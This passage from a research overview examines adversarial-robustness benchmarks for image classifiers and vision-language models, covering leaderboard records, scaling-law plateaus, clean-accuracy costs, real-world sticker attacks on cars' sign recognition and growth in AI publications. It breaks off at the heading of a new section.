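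ImageNet scores aren't comparable with these because the usual budget is half as large. The top model in *VanillaBench*, which covers 30 robust ImageNet models published from 2019 to 2024, has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The robust figure needs some caution, because the model is another that uses MeanSparse and the figure comes from standard AutoAttack alone. The 30 models average 46.69% robust accuracy. Serious work on ImageNet robustness started late. Singh, Croce and Hein still described adversarial training on ImageNet with newer network designs as unexplored in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). The same year, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* reported a new ImageNet record from better training settings.

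### MeanSparse and the quiet leaderboard

MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, on the theory that small deviations help the attacker more than the classifier. This also flattens the gradient. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared to raise the Bartoldson model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But when an attacker ran AutoAttack's two PGD variants with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for the flat step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the add-on.

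The other two MeanSparse entries on the ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to Peng and colleagues' network raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse raised the score from 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 42.25%. In all three cases the gain was an artefact of the test, and RobustBench did not flag any of the scores as potentially unreliable. RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which puts MeanSparse second. *VanillaBench* uses the standard AutoAttack column and so still describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

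A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has no entry newer than 2024, partly because upkeep is slow. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% would have taken first place, but it was still missing more than a year after publication. Croce and colleagues' code repository had not changed for most of a year by then, and its latest news item was from May 2022. The leaderboard also depends on developers to submit their models, and Wu's team may not have done so.

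Progress has also been slow. Wu and colleagues beat the 2024 record by only 1.3 points. Researchers are still publishing defences, but many test them on small networks, where gains don't raise the record. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, for example, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales the signals inside ResNet-18, a small standard network, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.28% to 47.28%. RobustBench has listed a network of similar size, trained with 100 million synthetic images, at 58.50% since 2021.

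Gonçalves and colleagues also re-tested seven earlier add-ons on the same network. Five raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by one to two points, and two, from papers at ICLR and ICML in 2021, lowered it slightly. All seven had raised accuracy under 20-step PGD. The new module raised it by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack.

### Where the gains came from

Some teams entered several versions of their model, so their results partly separate the causes. Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without extra real images, and the extra images raised its score from 57.14% to 65.87%. Replacing a much smaller network with the large one, when both used the extra images, added 3.1 points, so data mattered more than size, at least in 2020.

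Real images that resemble CIFAR-10 are limited in number, so developers turned to diffusion models, which learn from the existing training images and generate new ones. A small network trained with 100 million of these generated images reached the 58.50% above, more than Gowal and colleagues' large network reached without additional data. The quality of the synthetic images also matters. A large network trained in 2021 with 100 million of them reached 66.10%. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same network design and half as many images, produced by a better generator.

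Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, on different proportions of real and synthetic images. Its accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only the 50,000 real images, 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one, and 73.56% with synthetic images alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to about 94%. Once the generator had learned from the real images, training the network on them as well made little difference. A network that sees only 50,000 images seems to memorise how to resist attacks on those images rather than learn to resist attacks on new ones.

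Network design has contributed less. Peng and colleagues' modifications added 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer beat Wang and colleagues' network by 0.6 points after the same number of passes through the data (epochs), with a third of the parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The rest of the transformer's lead came from scale:

- the smaller transformer, 2,000 epochs: 71.31%
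- a larger transformer, 2,000 epochs: 72.17%
- the smaller transformer, 6,000 epochs: 72.52%
- the larger transformer, 10,000 epochs: 74.97%

All of this takes a lot of computation, because adversarial training has to attack every image before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training step takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, while their adversarial step takes 27 times as much. Ten attack steps account for 20 of the 27, and comparing the outputs and updating the network account for the other seven. An adversarial step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, before anyone enlarges the network or the dataset. Their record model, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train.

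Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holders had used computing power inefficiently by training too large a network on too few images. With the same amount of computing, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million.

### A predicted plateau

Those savings came out of a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. To fit one, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. Their main formula is

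L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

Here L is the model's loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network would reduce the first term, and more training images would reduce the second. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the researchers measured with FID, a standard score for how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. A perfect generator has an FID of zero, and their best had 1.65. With their fitted values, the formula becomes

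L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with N times D, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times the compute and leaves E′ unchanged.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss (L) to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their results, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With an unlimited network, unlimited images and a perfect generator, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that they report. With their best real generator, E′ is about 0.56 and the same formula gives a plateau of roughly 84%.

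They estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is nearly a billion times the compute used for their record model. Using 10^25 operations, several thousand times the record model's compute, would bring accuracy to about 86% with perfect data and 80% with data from a generator like theirs.

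The law did well within the range they tested. It predicted the loss on two sets of synthetic images that they had left out of the fit, and the training settings derived from it produced the record. The plateau is a much longer extrapolation, which assumes that the straight line between loss and accuracy continues well beyond any model they trained. A second formula, which they fitted to all their data, puts the irreducible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and by the same straight line that lowers the plateau to about 87%. The estimate of 10^30 is even less reliable, because close to a plateau a tiny change in the target greatly changes the computing required. With the rounded values above, the curve never quite reaches the human figure.

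The law also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way, so a better method would need a new fit. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is outside that family, slightly beat the record, but this is a small shift in the curve at most. Bartoldson and colleagues sensibly conclude that scaling up the current method won't solve the problem and that the field needs more efficient training and better architectures.

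### When the label stops fitting the picture

The plateau could have been a quirk of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. That means they were right about 64% of the time on the 2,629 hard images, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

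The benchmark relies on the assumption that changing each pixel value by eight steps never alters what a picture shows. This is mostly true when the attack targets a weak model, because a faint pattern that means nothing to a person is enough to fool it. Such patterns don't fool a robust model, so the attack has to add something that resembles another class. Eight steps are sometimes enough to do this on an image 32 pixels wide. In one example, the attack alters a picture of a horse until people no longer agree that it is a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer.

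Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose its official label, or if one chose it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the model, and the image often clearly showed that wrong class. The rest were unrecognisable. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

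A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, because a model could reach it only by giving answers that people would reject. But the 90% figure for people is uncertain. It comes from only three colleagues, who also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the images, so the attack can't have caused all their errors. The exact figure, 90.46%, is also generous because it assumes they would have labelled all 7,371 unchecked images correctly. The attack was designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that one designed for human vision might fool people more often.

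Removing the invalid images biases the model's score upward, because the team looked for them only among its failures. AutoAttack would also spoil different images when attacking a different model, so using a fixed list of 727 images to compare models would favour the one that produced it.

### How much of the gap has closed

The choice of ceiling affects how fast progress appears. Points gained are the simplest measure, but the last points before a ceiling are usually the hardest to gain. The share of the remaining gap that developers closed partly accounts for this. In 2017 the record was 55.96 points short of 100%, and by 2024 it had risen 29.67 points, closing 53% of that gap. If the ceiling is 90%, the 2017 gap was only 45.96 points, and the same gain closed 65% of it.

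| Period | Robust accuracy | Points gained | Gap to 100% closed | Gap to 90% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to October 2020 | 44.04% to 65.87% | 21.8 | 39% | 47% |
| October 2020 to mid-2024 | 65.87% to 73.71% | 7.8 | 23% | 32% |
| Whole period | 44.04% to 73.71% | 29.7 | 53% | 65% |

Progress slowed on every measure, but by different amounts. Robust accuracy rose by a little over a third as many points in the later period as in the earlier one. Measured as a share of the gap to 90%, the later gain was about two thirds of the earlier one. Counting Wu and colleagues' 74.97% as the current record would raise the totals for the whole period to 55% and 67%.

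The 90% column is less reliable for the early years, because the ceiling comes from images that AutoAttack generated to fool a strong 2024 model, while the 2017 model mostly failed on changes that people would hardly notice. Still, 90% is probably the fairer ceiling for judging how much improvement remains, which would be about 16 points instead of 26.

### What robust models lose on ordinary images

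A robust model has to ignore any clue that an attacker could reverse with a small change, even a usually reliable one, such as the faint textures that may help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Some theorists argue that this makes a loss of clean accuracy unavoidable, while others think better training can avoid it. The record models' clean accuracy rose from 87% to 94% along with their robust accuracy, but this doesn't show that the loss is avoidable, because ordinary models were already well ahead on clean accuracy.

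*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of each of 186 RobustBench models, across four tracks, with that of several ordinary ("vanilla") models: the best published by the same year, the median on a public leaderboard, and one with the same architecture. The ℓ2 track limits the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. The losses in clean accuracy below are averages, in percentage points.

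| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best of the year | Loss against median | Loss against same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 11.92 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.70 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.40 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.76 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

A twelve-point loss means that the average robust CIFAR-10 model gets one image in eight wrong, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary model. But that average covers every model since 2018, including many old and weak ones. The ten most robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track are on average 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model. The top ten are 13.1 points behind on ImageNet and 21.2 behind on CIFAR-100.

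Matching by year compares a robust model with the most accurate model available to someone who doesn't care about attacks, so the gap includes the effects of a different architecture and sometimes of far more training data. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models had reached 99.37% by 2019 and 99.50% by 2020, so most robust models are compared with the highest ordinary accuracy of any year. Matching by architecture comes closer to isolating the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, with 93.25% clean accuracy, is 6.25 points behind the best ordinary model but only 2.09 behind the ordinary network that *VanillaBench* pairs it with.

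That pairing is rough, though, because for 94 of the 184 models with an architecture match, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design, so *VanillaBench* used a related one. The stand-in for Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network has 40 layers and scores 95.34%. An ordinary 28-layer network of the same family scores 96.0%, so the stand-in probably understates the loss of accuracy. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.92 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 4.04 on the ℓ2 track and 8.52 on ImageNet, close to the figures above. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 17.47 to 13.96, but only ten models remain.

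Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. Many of the best robust models trained on millions of synthetic images, while their ordinary counterparts mostly had only the 50,000 real ones. An ordinary network might well do better with the same synthetic images, in which case the architecture comparison understates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness. For this reason, although Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's ordinary network, this is weak evidence that robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy.

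The year-matched figures also have weaknesses. The public leaderboard behind them has only 20 to 22 ordinary CIFAR models, after its current host, Hugging Face, trimmed it. It lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2018, although *VanillaBench* elsewhere reports 96.0% for a 2016 architecture. The low 2018 figure has little effect on the averages, because only one robust model on that track dates from that year.

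The loss of clean accuracy in robust models has shrunk over time, most clearly on ImageNet. Robust models from 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy there, 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, 13.7 points behind. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12.4 points to 8.1 over the same years.

Developers can also choose, within limits, how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES has a setting, β, that controls how heavily training penalises the model for changing its output under attack. When Wu and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 3 on their smaller transformer, clean accuracy rose from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. Lowering it to 2 added another 0.9 points of clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. A badly chosen setting can reduce clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy, so some of the loss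 in published models may be avoidable.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy in ways that tests on clean images don't measure. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, but adversarial training improves accuracy on average across all the kinds of image damage in the same test set.

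## Does robust accuracy say anything about safety or security in practice?

Low robust accuracy shows that an attacker who knows a model's weights could fool it, but high robust accuracy is much weaker evidence that a system using the model is secure. This is because most real attackers know less about the model and can change the image in ways the benchmark doesn't allow.

### A toy problem that is still unsolved

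According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small pixel changes as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy" and hoped that solutions to it would also help with harder problems.

The simplification has advantages. Changes within the budget rarely alter what an image shows, so the original label still applies and nobody has to judge each altered image. The attacker's goal is a formula, so a computer can search for the worst case. Clean accuracy is an average over typical images, so it doesn't measure how badly a model does when someone is trying to make it fail.

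Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the benchmark as a warning about larger models. The pixel problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though it is about as clearly defined as such problems get. Language models are harder to test. An attacker may type anything, and the goal is a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the result. Gradients work poorly on text because it comes in discrete pieces, and in the studies they cite, people found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may produce little progress.

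This is convincing as a warning about measurement. Researchers overstated robustness for years on a problem with a clear criterion of success, and they are likely to do so again on problems without one. It is less convincing about outcomes, because a company that runs a language model can close accounts, filter answers and patch weaknesses, and the pixel benchmark doesn't measure the effect of any of these defenses.

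### Attackers with easier options

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit. Under the strictest rules, attackers receive an image they didn't choose and must change it too slightly for anyone to notice. The pixel budget comes closest to this case. Other attackers only have to preserve the content, avoid suspicion or deliver a message, and some have no limits. Gilmer and colleagues found plausible real-world examples for every set of rules except the strictest.

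Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The picture must stay watchable, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and won't object to an obvious crop or border. Spammers make their images from scratch. A thief can hold anything up to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera.

Defence papers often use the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for missing ones anyway.

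Even when an attacker needs stealth, the pixel budget is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change many pixel values by far more than the eight steps the budget allows.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness within the budget carried over to other changes, using Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier. It had withstood many attacks within its budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line across images at random angles, using no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake. This was one model on an easy dataset, but it is direct evidence that a model can lead the field in robustness to small changes and still fail on something like a pen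 stroke.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Any defence that lowers clean accuracy, as nearly all those in *VanillaBench* do, makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow, who was one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point, and the paper includes his view. An attacker cares about how easy a mistake is to find and repeat, and whether it works on other models too, so a rare but reliable error can matter more than a common one. He suggested choosing between models according to how often attacks are likely. If a share p of all images comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

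(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

By this formula, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model is a better choice than RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has zero robust accuracy, only if more than 14.8% of images are attacks. For the 2024 record model, the threshold is 1.5%. It rises to 7.3% if the alternative is the best ordinary model, assuming attacks also reduce that model's accuracy to zero. The drop from 14.8% to 1.5% is arguably a more practical sign of progress than the rise in robust accuracy alone. But the formula gives every mistake equal weight and assumes that attackers stay within the budget.

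### How attackers behave

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers use simple tactics against working systems, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 cases, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

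In a 2021 contest, teams competed to get phishing pages past a detector in as few tries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 tries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, and attackers have to get past all of them to succeed. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated probing, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so attackers get little feedback. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends applying ordinary security practices to the whole system, partly because it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether a strange input is an attack or something new.

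None of this proves that attackers don't use gradients, and the presentation's closing answer to that question is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence, because a victim might never find out that someone had altered an image. The phishing sample also contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so any page that fooled it completely would be missing. There is better evidence that easy methods still work. While they do, attackers have little reason to use harder ones, but that could change if defenders block the easy methods.

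### What failing the test implies

Supporters of the benchmark reply that if a model fails on tiny changes, it can't be trusted against someone who may make larger ones. Rando and colleagues, like RobustBench's organisers, call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient. This reasoning is sound because a freer attacker can make every change that a restricted attacker can, so the model's accuracy against the freer attacker can't exceed its robust accuracy.

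However, this assumes that both attackers know the same amount about the model. In the standard test, the attacker can use the model's gradients. Someone who can only observe a finished product's behavior has to guess, or design the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. A model with a robust accuracy of zero may therefore withstand many real attacks.

Raising the upper limit also doesn't raise the accuracy below it, as the digit classifier showed. A rise from 66% to 74% on CIFAR-10 is therefore little reason to expect better security. Gilmer and colleagues propose testing models on kinds of visible change that developers held out of training. These changes are closer to what attackers actually do, and a model that fails on them can't be trusted against attackers with more freedom either.

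They would also prefer researchers to present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Carlini and colleagues allow for this too, since defence against a real attacker is only one of the three common reasons they list for measuring robustness.

### Does robustness come with general capability?

If models became more robust just by becoming more capable, a rising robustness score would show little beyond general progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on a range of safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The title refers to the risk that developers will present an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

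Ren and colleagues combined each language model's scores on twelve general tests into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which measures how similarly the two rank the same models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

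The two vision benchmarks for robustness had very different correlations with ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, and −41.8% for accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack at 8/255. Language models showed a similar split, with correlations of 81.5% for a set of questions that had fooled earlier models and −28.4% for a gradient-based attack on chat models. Ren and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A may once have measured something distinct but now mostly measures general accuracy.

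The negative correlation for PGD is easy to misread because the two vision results come from different sets of models. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues used 63 ordinary classifiers, from small, old networks to large, modern ones. For PGD, they used adversarially trained models. Their appendix lists 64 of these, and 52 are versions of four ResNet-type networks, mostly trained at different perturbation budgets. Training at a larger budget tends to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, so comparing such versions can by itself produce a negative correlation. The −41.8% probably reflects the choice of training budget more than whether more capable models are less robust. Testing ordinary classifiers would not have answered that question either, since nearly all of them would presumably score close to zero at 8/255.

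A low correlation shows that the more accurate models tested were not reliably more robust. Developers therefore can't count on general improvements to raise the robustness score, and a gain in that score probably has a more specific cause. But as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is good. A meaningless measure, such as the number of letters in a model's name, would presumably also have a low correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

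A property can be important even if it correlates highly with ImageNet accuracy. Misreading a difficult photograph can cause an accident, and the correlation only suggests that general progress will reduce such mistakes. The choice of measure can also change the correlation. Ren and colleagues tried two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a correlation of 98.5% with ImageNet accuracy and the other 15.2%.

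### Stickers on real traffic signs

Tests on commercial products are rarer than tests on academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. The attacks use visible stickers, so the pixel budget doesn't apply to them, but the tests show how well attacks developed on academic models work on products.

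Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different brand among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers chose three published attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a sign. The code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked them on academic models. Two worked about as well as in the original papers and one worked better. The researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public sign detectors.

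The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, each run three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The stickers had no effect in 28 combinations and worked on all three runs in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers, which had tested whether the attacks transferred between academic models, was 51.6%.

Both successful attacks were on stop-sign detection in the same car, whose speed-limit detection was unaffected. Published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work on a car. The two that succeeded had rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while the third had a rate of 89.8% and never worked.

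Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker trying to make it register a sign that doesn't exist only has to succeed once.

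Suppose an attack works independently with probability x on each of m stretches of road. The probability that it works on every stretch, and so hides a sign throughout, is x^m. The probability that it works on at least one, which is enough to create a false sign, is 1 − (1 − x)^m. If x is 50% and m is 5, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to re-score the published attacks on academic detectors. Even when the attacker knew everything about the detector, one attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and the strongest attack's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. When the attacks had to transfer to other detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. But memory helps attackers who want to create false signs. An attack that makes signs appear, from the same research group as the strongest hiding attack, had a re-scored transfer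 rate of 64.2%.

Memory is plausibly part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the car results neatly. The only car without it resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it, and the car that the stickers fooled has it. The test speed may also have mattered. The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park used for the tests. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with less than four at 30 mph. A slow car has many more chances to detect a sign and store it, so more attacks might have succeeded at normal speeds.

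Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every sale by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands. On average, the academic results overstated the danger to these cars. But a published sticker attack defeated stop-sign detection every time in a car from a major brand.

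### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can do far more than a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they still aren't robust to small crafted changes. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open model, fails almost completely at 8/255. LLaVA processes images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Versions of LLaVA whose CLIP network had been adversarially trained kept part of their performance.

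Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also found that models without such training fell to near zero. Large-scale adversarial training on images and text together produced the robustness that carried over best to a full vision-language model, while large-scale training on images alone was not enough. Malik also found that randomly transforming each image before the model processed it raised ordinary models to about the level of robust ones. Malik presents this as a defence against attackers who can't see inside the system. The re-tests of earlier randomised defences are a good reason to expect less from it against attackers who can.

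Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in accuracy under attack either. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision under PGD. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. The two models differ in both design and training, so the comparison can't show why.

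Letting a model reason for longer may make it more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 models classified attacked images more accurately when given more computing power to answer. The attack budget was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 figure, but the attacks were designed on other models. Accuracy on clean images also rose, so part of the gain may have been a general improvement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used stronger attacks, designed with full access to the target model, and found that extra computing power helped models with adversarial training more than those without it, which gained little.

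Adversarial training doesn't necessarily help with other kinds of difficult image. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural adversarial images and found that a version of CLIP trained to resist small changes did worse than standard CLIP. Recent models did better than older ones at answering questions about such images, but they still lost a lot of accuracy.

Ordinary image damage also causes large losses in accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 kinds and degrees of alteration, none of which involved an attacker. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the worst alterations lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy the models lost. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening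 lowered it by only 1.6.

Larger models did not reliably lose less in the worst cases. Among three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the smallest (4 billion parameters) lost up to 26.3 points on MMBench, and the largest (30 billion) lost up to 29.4.

Ren and colleagues' method can also be applied to the nine models that Saxena and colleagues compared directly. On MMBench, the correlation between clean accuracy and average resistance to the alterations, measured relative to how much the image helps each model, is about 55%. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions where the models rely less on the image, it is about −60%. Nine models are too few for either figure to be reliable, but the opposite signs do not support the idea that robustness to everyday damage simply follows from accuracy.

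None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. The most demanding attacks require a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their best models. Outsiders can still try attacks designed on other models, but a model that passes these weaker tests may still be easy to fool for someone with full access.

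## How fast has deep-learning research output grown?

AI publications of all kinds have doubled about every eight years since 2013, and computer-science preprints on arXiv about every three and a half years. In four arXiv categories close to machine learning, the doubling time up to 2020 was 23 months. These figures are compatible because each covers a different set of papers and a different period.

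### AI publications since 2013

Stanford HAI's count is the broadest and has the slowest growth rate, rising from about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. It draws on OpenAlex, which covers journals, conferences, books and preprint sites. A program called the CSO Classifier picks out the AI papers by matching each title and abstract to a map of about 15,000 computer-science topics. The classifier looks for exact topic names and words with related meanings, then drops outliers and adds broader subject areas.

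If growth is steady, two counts are enough to calculate a doubling time:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁ / N₀)

The doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₀), where N₀ is the first count, N₁ is the last, and t is the number of years between them. The last count is 2.53 times the first, and they are 11 years apart. This gives a doubling time of 11 × 0.693 / 0.93 = 8.2 years, which is equivalent to growth of 8.8% a year.

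The formula uses only the two end points. Output grew 6.3% in 2024, and at that rate it would take more than 11 years to double.

AI is also a wider field than deep learning. Stanford HAI's topics include logic and reasoning, evolutionary computation and knowledge-based systems. Many AI researchers in 2013 still worked with methods other than neural networks, and deep learning has since replaced much of that work. The number of deep-learning papers has therefore almost certainly grown faster than the total number of AI papers.

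### Preprints on arXiv

arXiv publishes its own yearly totals. *Article statistics for 2013* lists 13,659 computer-science papers and *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823, ten times as many. The 2025 papers alone are equal to about 4.6% of everything researchers had submitted to arXiv in any field between August 1991 and March 2026, going by the total in *Monthly Submissions*.

The totals in *Article statistics for 2019* and *Article statistics for 2022* make it possible to split the period. Growth was far from steady.

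| Series | Period | First count | Last count | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 257,890 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| arXiv computer science | 2013–2025 | 13,659 | 136,823 | 21.2% | 3.6 years |
| arXiv computer science | 2013–2019 | 13,659 | 47,408 | 23.0% | 3.3 years |
| arXiv computer science | 2019–2022 | 47,408 | 70,084 | 13.9% | 5.3 years |
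| arXiv computer science | 2022–2025 | 70,084 | 136,823 | 25.0% | 3.1 years |

Someone who stopped counting in 2022 would have concluded that growth was slowing down. Over the next three years the yearly total almost doubled.

Monthly figures are even easier to misread. arXiv received 8,432 computer-science papers in January 2025 and 13,732 in October, a rise of 63% in nine months. By December, submissions had fallen to 10,905. October was also the busiest month of 2022, and submissions that year were 28% lower in December than in October. A growth rate should therefore compare whole years, or at least the same month in different years.

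### Why one count doubles in 23 months and another in eight years

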